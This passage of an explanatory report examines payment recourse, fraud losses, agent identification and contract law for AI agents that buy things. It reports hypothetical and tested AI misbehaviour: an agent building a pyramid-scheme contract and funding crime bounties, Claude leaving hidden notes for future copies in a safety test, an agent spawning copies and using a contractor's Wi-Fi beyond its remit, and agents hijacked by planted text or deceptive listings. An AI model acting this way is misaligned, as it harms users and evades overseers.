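For services that run on a computer, A402 is designed to avoid the need for refunds. The buyer's money goes into escrow, and the seller runs the service inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The seller receives an incomplete payment signature, which it can complete only if the hardware has run the program. A402 also links this step to delivery of the result, so neither side should be able to keep both the money and the service.

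Li and colleagues' prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second, with a delay of about 350 milliseconds. They assume the hardware is secure and exclude attacks that extract secrets from it indirectly, for example by measuring its timing. A402 also can't verify quality. The hardware can prove that a program fetched the market data, but not that the data was correct.

### Freezing tokens

The companies behind the main stablecoins can interfere with payments after settlement. Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements.

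The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law that President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin companies to be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens to comply with a lawful order. It takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. The Act also requires companies to back their tokens with reserves and publish how holders can redeem the tokens for dollars. But redemption helps whoever holds the token, which in case C is the dishonest seller. The Act gives the buyer no equivalent of a chargeback.

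Freezing a payment is a poor substitute for reversing it. A freeze stops the seller from spending the money but doesn't by itself return it to the buyer, and a thief can move or exchange the tokens within minutes. Few people would seek a court order over $480, let alone $30. If stablecoin companies froze money whenever a buyer complained, dishonest buyers could use false claims to lock up honest sellers' funds. To prevent that, the companies would have to investigate disputes as banks do.

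### Does Regulation E cover stablecoins?

Regulation E applies only when someone moves "funds" from an "account" at a financial institution, and courts have had to decide whether those words cover crypto.

In *Rider v. Uphold HQ* (2023), a federal district court in New York held that cryptocurrency can count as funds. That helps stablecoin users, since a token used for payments at a steady dollar value is more like money than most cryptocurrencies are. The same year, another judge of that court dismissed a customer's claim in *Yuille v. Uphold HQ* because the law covers only accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and this customer had used the account to invest. Neither ruling binds other courts.

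In January 2025, the CFPB proposed interpreting Regulation E so that "funds" would include stablecoins and "accounts" would include some crypto wallets. It withdrew the proposal that May. The withdrawal didn't exclude stablecoins from the regulation, so whether it covers them remained a question for the courts.

For agents, the answer probably depends on who holds the wallet and what it is for. If a company holds a customer's USDC so that an agent can buy household goods, the customer can reasonably argue that the wallet is a consumer account, and has a stronger case than the investor in *Yuille*. Someone who personally controls the wallet's key would have a much harder time arguing this, because no institution holds the account. A developer whose agent buys data for a business would fail the household test.

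Winning this argument wouldn't help a customer in case C, because Regulation E doesn't treat missing goods as an error. It could help in case D if a thief stole the key to a wallet that a company holds for the customer.

### Case C: the seller sends nothing

A customer who paid $480 by credit card could make the issuer investigate. With a stablecoin, the customer's position depends on which system the agent used:

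| System | How the customer might get the money back | Whom the customer has to trust | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary x402 | The seller chooses to send a refund | The seller | In use, mostly for tiny payments |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | Reclaim the money if the operator hasn't captured it by the deadline; after that, ask for a refund | The operator | Live on Base and available to Shopify merchants |
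| authCapture for x402 | The same, with an arbiter if the operator's system includes one | The operator named in the seller's payment request, and any arbiter | Accepted specification, tested on Base |
| ASP | Challenge the payment in time, or ask for a refund | The operator, the shop's order system and any arbiter | Design with no measured results |
| A402 | No help with a laptop; for a computer service, the seller isn't paid unless it delivers | The maker of the trusted hardware | Measured prototype |

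The Commerce Payments Protocol also has a "charge" option, which sends the money through escrow to the seller in a single step. If the shop uses it, nothing remains in escrow for the customer to reclaim when the laptop doesn't arrive. Before it signs, an agent therefore has to check which option the shop uses, as well as which protocol, and when the operator will capture the money if it is to protect the customer.

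## Crypto fraud: what the losses show about payments without recourse

Agents have made few large stablecoin purchases, so nobody can yet measure how often such purchases go wrong. But people have been sending crypto to strangers for years, using payments that no company had to reverse and addresses that didn't show who owned them. Most of the people who were defrauded weren't shopping, but their losses are the closest available record of how ordinary people fare without recourse.

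### What the annual figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received complaints of $20.9 billion in losses to internet crime in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints involving crypto made up 18% of all complaints and $11.4 billion, or 54%, of the losses.

The FBI counts any complaint that mentions virtual currency as involving cryptocurrency, whether or not the victim paid with it. The loss figures are based on what victims report, though analysts adjust them and try to remove duplicates.

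The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database of fraud reports. *The Rising Scam Economy* (FTC, 2026) reports $15.9 billion in losses from 3 million fraud reports in 2025. Bank payments accounted for the most money lost, followed by crypto. The FBI contributes complaints to this database, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

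The FTC's breakdown of 2024 fraud losses includes $1.42 billion lost through crypto payments (Banking Dive, 2025), while the FBI's figures imply about $9.3 billion. One likely reason for the difference is that many victims wire dollars to a crypto exchange, buy tokens there and send them to the scammer. The FTC may record that as a bank payment, while the FBI labels it crypto. The FTC's breakdown also has large gaps, since bank transfers, crypto and credit cards together account for only about $3.8 billion of the $12.5 billion that people reported losing that year.

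Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, adds up the money that reached addresses it has linked to scams anywhere in the world. In an article republished by Asia Times, it counted at least $14 billion for 2025 and projected that the figure could exceed $17 billion as it identified more addresses. Its estimates for a given year have grown by an average of 24% from one report to the next. The 2024 figure, for example, rose from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. The projection is reasonable, but *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reported $17 billion as the amount stolen, including about $3 billion that Chainalysis had not yet found.

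All these counts miss some fraud, but nobody knows how much. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It estimates that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's figure for crypto losses by about seven, to $80.7 billion. That would make American losses alone nearly five times what Chainalysis expects to find worldwide. Either most scam addresses remain unknown or the multiplier is too high.

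### Few of the victims were shopping

The FBI's breakdown of crypto complaints shows how little of this money went on purchases. The averages here are losses divided by complaints.

| Type of crypto complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 61,559 | $7.28 billion | $118,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 17,355 | $1.23 billion | $71,000 |
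| Business email compromise | 1,526 | $84 million | $55,000 |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 4,761 | $76 million | $16,000 |
| Extortion | 23,797 | $63 million | $2,700 |

Non-payment and non-delivery account for less than 1% of the $11.4 billion in crypto losses. That share overstates losses like case C, the laptop that never arrives, because the category also includes poor-quality goods and sellers whose customers never paid. The total is therefore almost no evidence of how often goods bought with stablecoins fail to arrive. The low share doesn't show that such purchases are safe, because people may buy few goods with crypto.

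In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a business contact's email account and sends false payment instructions. Victims lost $3.0 billion to this fraud in 2025, and complaints that mention crypto account for less than 3% of that. Thieves can evidently steal large sums through ordinary bank transfers, which, like crypto payments, have no chargeback. Crypto makes recovery harder, but victims who paid by bank transfer can also have very little recourse.

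### How an investment scam moves the money

Crypto investment scams cost Americans more than any other internet crime in 2025. The FBI says organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficked people as forced labour.

A scam usually starts with a text message, an advertisement or a match on a dating app. Joshua Kern, a Colorado author who appears in the Kansas City Fed's *The Future of Financial Fraud*, met someone online in February 2025 and says he was persuaded to invest through a crypto platform he thought was legitimate.

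According to the FBI, the scammers soon move the conversation to a messaging app and may introduce the victim to a group of supposed experts. The victim sends crypto to a fake trading platform, which displays invented profits. The scammers then offer loans to encourage larger investments. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, and they disappear once the victim stops paying.

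Several companies may handle the money before it reaches the scammer. A victim who doesn't already own crypto might withdraw savings from a pension, move them to a bank account and then send them to an exchange to buy some. The pension company, the bank and the exchange can each ask questions or delay the transfer. Once the tokens reach the scammer's address, there may be no practical chance to stop the money until the scammer tries to sell them through an exchange that checks its customers.

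The FBI's Operation Level Up tries to reach victims before they send more money. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. FBI agents stopped one person from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and another from selling a house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved victims $226 million that year. The true savings may be lower, since some victims might have run out of money or become suspicious anyway, but the estimate shows how much loss an outsider can prevent by interrupting a payment.

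Authorisation offered these victims little protection, because American law usually counts a payment as authorised even when a fraudster tricked the customer into sending it. UK rules, by contrast, make banks reimburse many people tricked into making bank transfers. The missing functions were identification, which would have shown the victim who ran the platform, and reversal of the payment once the victim discovered the fraud.

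Crypto fraud, however, often leaves good evidence. Burns Koven (2026), testifying for Chainalysis before a Senate committee, said that transparent blockchains can help investigators map the networks behind scams. Chainalysis sells tools for this, but the point is sound because anyone can follow stolen tokens from one public address to the next. Even so, a victim may be able to trace the money and have no way to recover it.

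That allows a second fraud, in which criminals pose as law firms, government officials or recovery specialists and charge victims to retrieve their tokens. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about crypto recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, though some of those losses may come from the original scams.

### How much investigators froze

When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can try to freeze it. Under its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* for transfers within the United States, the FBI sends the details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks the bank to freeze the account.

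Banks can freeze an account used for fraud, as a 2025 case shows. In March, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to an account the fraudsters were using. The FBI alerted the banks, which froze the account and found that other victims had sent money there too. The account's owner was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

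The freeze also protected a city government office in Oregon, which wired more than $6 million to the same account a month later. Because the recipient bank already knew about the fraud, it contacted the bank in Oregon, which recalled the wire. A bank can identify an account's owner and check its history, but a crypto thief can create a new address for every victim, with no history and no bank behind it.

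In 2025, the FBI used this procedure and its international counterpart in 3,900 cases, and froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take. This is not a recovery rate for fraud in general, because the cases made up only about 0.4% of all complaints and the frozen money equalled about 3% of all reported losses. Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it.

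The 58% is even less informative for crypto victims, because the procedure depends on banks. It can help if the money is still in a bank account, and the FBI reversed wires for some victims of crypto investment scams. Once the victim has bought tokens and sent them away, the request has to go to an exchange or, for the main stablecoins, to the company that can freeze them.

### Are cards safer?

The FBI's 2025 totals for card fraud and crypto losses measure different things, because credit card fraud is a type of crime in the FBI's system, while crypto is a label that can apply to any crime. The FBI recorded $283 million in credit card and check fraud that year, about one-fortieth of the losses in crypto complaints.

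The FTC's breakdown is a fairer comparison because it sorts losses by how the victim paid. In 2024, people reported losing $275 million by credit card, about a fifth of what they lost by crypto. Credit cards appeared in more reports than any other payment method (108,881), but the average loss was about $2,500, compared with about $44,000 for bank transfers. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) puts 2025 losses by credit card and payment app at $737 million, compared with more than $4 billion by bank transfer or crypto.

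Credit card fraud seems to be common, with fairly small losses, while fraud by crypto and bank transfer is rarer and can be ruinous. Chargebacks probably explain only part of the difference. A credit card also has a spending limit, and its issuer can decline a suspicious payment. Someone trying to send $118,000 to a fake trading platform by credit card would usually hit the limit or have the payment declined before they needed a chargeback.

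Complaint data may also understate card fraud. A cardholder who gets a refund from the issuer has little reason to report the fraud to the government, and a count of consumers' losses leaves out what merchants and issuers lose.

Comparing the safety of payment methods requires a loss rate, such as dollars lost to fraud per $100 spent. Banks and card networks know how much people spend by card, but there is no reliable figure for crypto spending, because most of the money moved on a blockchain isn't payment for goods.

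TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) found that illicit addresses received $158 billion in 2025. That was 1.2% of the crypto activity it could attribute, but 2.7% of the money flowing through exchanges and similar companies. Neither percentage is a fraud rate, because about $93 billion of the total went to organisations and jurisdictions under sanctions, and much of that involved a single Russian token.

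Dividing Chainalysis's $14 billion in scam payments by TRM's roughly $13 trillion in total activity gives about 11 cents per $100. That rate is misleadingly low because the total includes large transfers by traders and exchanges that scammers were unlikely to intercept. Dividing the same losses by what people spend in shops with crypto would give a misleadingly high rate, since most victims thought they were investing. The data support the claim that people lose very large sums through payments they can't reverse, but they aren't enough to calculate how much riskier it is to buy a laptop with stablecoin than with a card.

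### Marino and Juels on agents with crypto

So far, the fraudsters and their victims have been people. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, consider what happens when an AI agent holds the money. They are also concerned with smart contracts, which are programs that live on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money automatically. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

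1. AI agents can cause harm by making mistakes, by serving a bad user or by pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend.
2. Conventional money passes through banks and other companies that can identify the parties, stop a payment or reverse it.
3. Blockchains lack these controls. Nobody can stop or undo a transfer, and an address need not reveal its owner.
4. Smart contracts also let strangers do business without trusting each other, because the program guarantees payment when its conditions are met.
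5. Agents can get access to these tools, either because a developer provides a wallet or because they learn to use one on their own.
6. Agents can therefore do harm with crypto that would be harder to do with conventional money.

Marino and Juels divide this harm into three kinds. "Autonomy" means no one can stop or undo what the agent does, "anonymity" means no one can trace it to a particular agent, and "automaticity" means the agent can hire collaborators who trust the program to pay them.

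They illustrate all three with an agent whose user tells it to increase its crypto holdings. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Shutting down the agent wouldn't remove the contract, which could keep attracting victims, and investigators might never learn which agent wrote it. The agent could then use the proceeds to fund another contract that pays a bounty for a crime.

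Marino and Juels at first state the third premise too strongly. They write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", but later acknowledge that the companies behind USDC and Tether can freeze tokens. They also concede that exchanges can identify users, that public ledgers can expose people who hoped to stay anonymous, and that Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. Agents that pay with x402 mostly use USDC, so the premise applies less to them than to an agent holding bitcoin.

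Marino and Juels reply that users can avoid the controls by choosing exchanges with weak identity checks or by using mixers, which combine many people's funds to hide where each payment came from. An agent may not need an exchange if it can buy what it wants directly with stablecoins. That reply is fairly persuasive, because sellers on x402 already accept stablecoins for data and computing power.

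The sixth premise is a prediction, and the evidence for it is thin. The best-known real agent in the paper, Terminal of Truths, promoted a crypto token on social media until its own holding was worth more than $1 million. This shows that an agent with a wallet can make money by influencing people, but it isn't an example of an agent setting up a fraud that nobody could stop. Marino and Juels also accept that better safety training may make their worries less pressing.

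The argument is strongest for irreversible mistakes. An agent can send money to the wrong address without bad intentions or unusual skill. If the payment is in a token that nobody can freeze, the owner gets it back only if a stranger returns it.

Many of the safeguards that Marino and Juels suggest would restore functions that blockchains removed. They include spending limits, reversible transactions, human approval for unusual payments and switches that disable a harmful smart contract. Each has a drawback. If someone can switch off a contract, for example, its users have to trust that person, which defeats part of the contract's purpose. A developer can impose a spending limit on a wallet it provides, but not on one that an agent sets up without the developer's knowledge.

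### How agents differ from scam victims

Agents lack some of the weaknesses that investment scammers exploit. They don't need companionship or worry about retirement, and software can restrict what they spend. If a developer puts $200 in an agent's wallet and allows it to pay only ten approved sellers, the agent can lose at most $200, however persuasive the scammer. The average loss in a crypto investment complaint is $118,000.

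The limit works only if the person who sets it isn't being deceived. A scammer who has spent two months winning someone's trust could ask that person to add a new payee and put more money in the wallet. The agent would then make a payment that its principal had authorised. The agent could warn its principal, much as Operation Level Up does, or check the address against a list of known scam addresses. But it would need permission to question the instruction, and the scammer would tell the victim to ignore the warning.

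Agents are also easier to deceive in large numbers. Workers in scam compounds have to keep up a separate conversation with each victim, while a fraudster can write one dishonest product description that thousands of agents can read. In Li, Wang and Wang's simulated directory, AI models chose a seller with such a description about 70% of the time. If 10,000 real agents did the same and each spent $20, the seller would collect about $140,000.

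Spending limits wouldn't prevent a fraud that took small sums from many agents. The small payments would also make the fraud harder to notice. Some principals might never find out that their agent had bought a worthless file. The FBI's figures depend on people filing complaints, and few would file one about a $20 loss. The fraud could therefore grow large without adding much to the published totals.

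Once someone notices a fraud, agents may be easier to protect than people. The FBI had to contact victims and convince them that their investment was fake, whereas an agent provider could block the seller's address for all its customers in one update. Customers of other providers would remain exposed unless the companies shared what they knew, and agents that developers run themselves might not receive the update.

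The FBI has a category for complaints related to AI, with $893 million in losses for 2025. It covers any complaint that mentions AI. In AARP's examples, scammers use AI to deceive people by cloning a relative's voice or making fake videos to promote investments. The category doesn't separate out losses from AI agents that were deceived while spending someone's money, so even a sharp rise in those losses would be hard to see.

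## Identification: tracing an agent to a person who can answer for it

Victims of crypto fraud can often follow their money to an address on a public ledger without learning whose address it is. When AI agents buy and sell, someone who loses money may need to know which software acted, which person or firm it acted for, and who can be made to pay. Each answer may lead to a different party. For example, a shop's sales agent could run on an American company's model and act for an owner abroad, while a US customer could realistically recover money only from the acquirer that signed up the shop.

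### Bank accounts and software wallets

US banks must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank generally also asks who owns or controls it. So when an agent pays by card, the bank that issued the card knows whose card it is, and the merchant's bank knows who runs the shop. Neither bank necessarily knows that software made the purchase.

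Identity checks can also lead to the wrong person, as in the Missouri property fraud, where the account belonged to another scam victim. But they at least give investigators someone to question.

An agent can create a crypto wallet without applying to anyone. Its software picks a very large random number as the secret key and calculates the matching address, all in a fraction of a second. Suppose a seller's agent receives a $480 payment at such an address, sends the money elsewhere and shuts down. The customer may never learn what the software was, whom it worked for or whether anyone is left to sue.

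A seller is hardest to identify when the customer knows only its wallet address. Many wallets are less anonymous than that. A company that holds wallets for developers usually has the developers' account details, and a shop that accepts stablecoins may have a registered business name.

### What blockchain tracing reveals

An investigator who has a seller's address can see every payment in and out of it, with amounts and times. Grouping wallets that share a funder, as Ling and colleagues did with x402, can suggest which ones have the same owner. If the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the police or a court can demand the account holder's name.

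The ledger doesn't show what software used a key. Several agents can share one wallet, and one agent can use hundreds of wallets. When Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to match x402 payments to particular agents in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, they could credit a payment to an agent only if no other registered agent was using the same wallet at the time.

Mixers and lax exchanges can prevent tracing, and even a name from a careful exchange may belong to someone the thief paid to open an account. Tracing also cannot show that planted text prompted a payment, as in case D.

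### The ERC-8004 registry

If a buyer doesn't know a seller's legal identity, it might rely on the seller's reputation instead. ERC-8004 is a public standard for doing this with AI agents. It has an identity registry, where each agent gets a number and can link to a file describing its services, and a reputation registry, where others can rate the agent. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working registry for these checks.

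Researchers collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch on January 29, 2026 to May 13, and found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
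| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service. The study's summary calls these services live, but the count required only a declaration, so fewer may have worked. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file, and people had registered nearly half of the agents in batches of up to 182.

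A registration doesn't reliably show who runs an agent. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to other addresses. Because the identities are transferable tokens, a dishonest seller could buy one that already has good ratings.

The ratings were even less useful. Reviewers used the same field for scores out of five, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses.

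One extreme rating can also change an agent's average to almost any value. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even if the registry capped each rating at 100, the median agent could reach an average of 90 with one more perfect score.

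ERC-8004 forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new wallet. To look for such Sybil identities (false identities controlled by one party), Xiong and colleagues traced the first funds in each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a source. This method can flag innocent people, because two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could share a first funder. The shares of reviewers flagged are therefore too high if exchange accounts remained among the funders. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

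The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging all the ratings and expects other companies to build better scores, but those companies would still have to start from these records. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction, limiting each reviewer's influence and making that influence more expensive as the stakes rise. Proof of payment wouldn't be enough by itself, because sellers can pay themselves, as one operator on x402 did millions of times.

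Even honest ratings would be a poor substitute for knowing who the seller is. A reputation deters fraud only if losing it costs the seller more than the fraud brings in. Xiong and colleagues measured agents' x402 income on Base where they could, and the median agent had received 70 cents. An agent like that could steal $480, abandon its identity and register again. Bad ratings from its old customers wouldn't return their money. Reputation makes more sense for purchases of a few cents from a seller that depends on repeat business, provided the ratings come from real buyers.

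### What counts as one agent?

A registry gives each agent a number, but it is unclear what the number should refer to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. Someone lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude agent that approved the connection.

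An agent shopping for a laptop could be just as hard to identify. It might start ten copies to compare shops, then hand the checkout to a different company's model. The copies begin with the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but each reads different web pages. During a long search, the provider might update the model or change its standing instructions. The copies might disappear once the order goes through. "The agent that bought the laptop" could mean the model, one copy, the whole group or the account that started the group.

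An agent might also pass information from one copy to the next. Hadfield and Koh describe a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal, much as a bank's identity checks do. "Thick" identification picks out the agent itself, as something with stable goals. They argue for thick identification roughly as follows:

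1. Principals can't foresee or monitor every decision their agents make.
2. Holding only principals liable will therefore leave some harm undeterred.
3. Agents pursue goals and adapt to obstacles and costs, so penalties can change what they do.
4. A penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goal.
5. The law therefore needs to tell agents apart by their goals.

They explain the fourth step with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If people always blame Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both twins are satisfied whenever either one succeeds, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. Copies of an AI model could be like the twins in either case.

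For consumer purchases, the second step is the weakest. A principal who can't predict an agent's choices can still give it a small budget, and a provider can block payments above that limit. Making principals and providers answer for losses would give them a reason to set and enforce these limits, and no one would have to decide how many agents took part. Thick identification matters more if agents run businesses for months with little supervision.

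### A company for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once the new owner was on public record.

Each A-corp would have a digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other agents, such as spending up to $500 on stock. An action without the certificate wouldn't legally count as the A-corp's. A customer who bought a laptop from an A-corp could use the certificate to find the company and its owner, even if the agent that made the sale no longer existed.

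The certificate provides thin identification directly, and Arbel and colleagues expect thick identification to follow from competition. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so an A-corp's managers would avoid sharing control with agents that might waste its assets. A-corps that shared control with wasteful agents would run out of money. In the long run, the survivors would behave like single agents with coherent goals, and the threat of damages would influence them.

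Long-run competition may discipline a business that wants to last. But a fraudulent shop may need to survive only a week, and its owner would be glad to see it close before the complaints arrived. Competition also doesn't help the people the shop has already cheated.

Fraudsters could also avoid registering, or pay someone with no money to be the registered owner. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough, so they would make it a condition of access to US markets, computing power and the like. This could put pressure on large companies, but a small agent running on a home computer and accepting stablecoins would be harder to stop. Other scholars doubt the whole approach. Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be mostly useful for crime.

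A properly registered A-corp could still have no money to pay a customer it has harmed. The proposal would let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but the customer would have to prove that they could have prevented it. Requiring A-corps to hold capital or insurance could make payment more likely.

Public ownership records also threaten privacy. If people used A-corps for personal shopping, anyone who linked a certificate to a purchase might learn who had bought a pregnancy test or a book about bankruptcy. A registry could instead treat certificates like car number plates, which anyone can write down while the authorities control access to the owner's name. It would publish certificates and release names only for a court claim or a serious complaint. This would protect honest owners better, but a customer with a $30 claim might not find the name worth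 pursuing.

### Registered agents on card networks

Card networks can register the company that offers an agent and make that company responsible for its software's keys, so they don't need to decide what counts as one agent.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognise an approved agent before the agent pays. The agent digitally signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's registered public key. The signature covers the web address, the time and a one-time number, so a thief who copies a request can't reuse it at another shop or send it again a day later. The agent can also indicate whether it is browsing or trying to pay.

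Mastercard puts more emphasis on the payment itself. It registers and verifies agents before they can use Agent Pay, and gives them tokens that mark their payments as made by an agent. EMVCo, the standards body that the big card networks jointly own, has a draft framework for agent payments. A shared standard could let merchants recognise agents the same way on every network.

These systems are much better than ERC-8004 at helping a customer trace an agent to someone who can answer for it. The network knows the provider, the issuer knows the cardholder and the acquirer knows the merchant. But a network can keep out small developers, whose agents may be safe. A shop that can recognise an agent might block it or show it higher prices. The signature identifies the software's key but doesn't show that the software made a sensible decision. Signed mandates have the same limit.

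### Agents that look like the customer

An agent that uses a customer's own login avoids this kind of registration. Browsers normally send websites a short description of themselves, called a user-agent string. Unlike a signature, this string is only text, so software can send any description.

Identification was central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the AI company behind the Comet browser. Comet's optional Assistant can shop on Amazon for a customer who has logged in. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon objected that Perplexity wouldn't use a user-agent string that showed when an agent was active, which would have let Amazon block it. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

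Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district judge barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order and then threw it out on August 4. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The law applies to "whoever" gains access without permission, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity.

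In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the judges. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

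The new accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling relied on the finding that Perplexity didn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Smith left open whether different facts about Perplexity's control of the Assistant would change the result. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service.

A bank might cite the ruling against a customer, arguing that if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, the customer also initiates the Assistant's payments. But the court interpreted only the word "access" in two computer crime laws, and said it wasn't deciding whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways.

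Banks have the same trouble recognising agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that several large US banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. Other agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the user.

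One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell one agent from another, or an agent the customer had authorised from one that had broken in. These accounts come from unnamed sources and include no count of cases. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named in the report, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The difficulty is understandable, though, because a correct password shows only that someone or something knows it. Many banks are moving towards read-only access, which would let them recognise an agent and let it see an account but not move money.

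### The missing laptop and the hijack

| How the agent pays | Which software acted? | Whom did it act for? | Who might have to return the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network's agent token | The network knows the registered provider | The cardholder, whom the issuer has identified | The merchant, through its acquirer |
| Customer's own login and saved card | Often unknown | Probably the account holder, unless a thief has the password | The merchant, through its acquirer |
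| Wallet that a company holds | The company may know | The company's customer | The seller, if the buyer can find it |
| Wallet that software created | Often unknown | Often unknown | The seller, if the buyer can find it |

In case C, where the laptop never arrives, a customer whose agent paid by card doesn't need to know who owns the shop, because the issuer can pursue the money through the acquirer. It makes little difference whether a person or an agent ran the shop.

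A customer who pays with stablecoin has to find the shop's owner. An ERC-8004 listing with excellent ratings might lead only to another wallet, whose owner could have bought the ratings for less than a cent each. An A-corp certificate would be far more useful, if the shop had one and its registered owner was real. An agent could refuse to pay more than, say, $20 to any seller that hasn't given a verifiable legal name.

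Knowing which software acted matters much more in case D. If planted text made a registered agent pay a thief by card, the bank can tell from the agent's signature or token which provider to ask for the log. The thief also needed a merchant account to receive the money, so an acquirer has a name on file, though it may belong to someone the thief recruited. If the agent instead used the customer's login, the bank may not know that a log exists.

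If the thief instead stole the card number and bought directly, the missing agent signature helps the customer only slightly, as long as many honest agents also shop without one.

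## Contracts and courts: whether an agent's deal binds and who decides a dispute

A customer who can name the seller still has to show that the seller owes them something. That depends mostly on the contract, which is legally separate from the payment.

If an agent orders a $480 laptop from a supplier that bills customers 30 days later, it makes a contract before anyone has paid. A payment can also be valid when the contract isn't. If the seller lied about the laptop, the bank sees a payment the customer authorised, but the customer may be entitled to cancel the contract and demand the money back from the seller.

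The difference can also hurt the customer. A chargeback returns the money without cancelling the contract, so after the issuer in case B refunds the $740, the shop may still be able to sue the customer for the price if the agent had apparent authority to place the order.

Some deals involve no payment. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant loses an evening's trade at that table and has no card to charge.

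### How a program's deal becomes its user's

US law has long accepted that software can make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York, which has its own electronic signatures law. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. A customer therefore can't escape an agent's purchase just by proving that they never saw the order.

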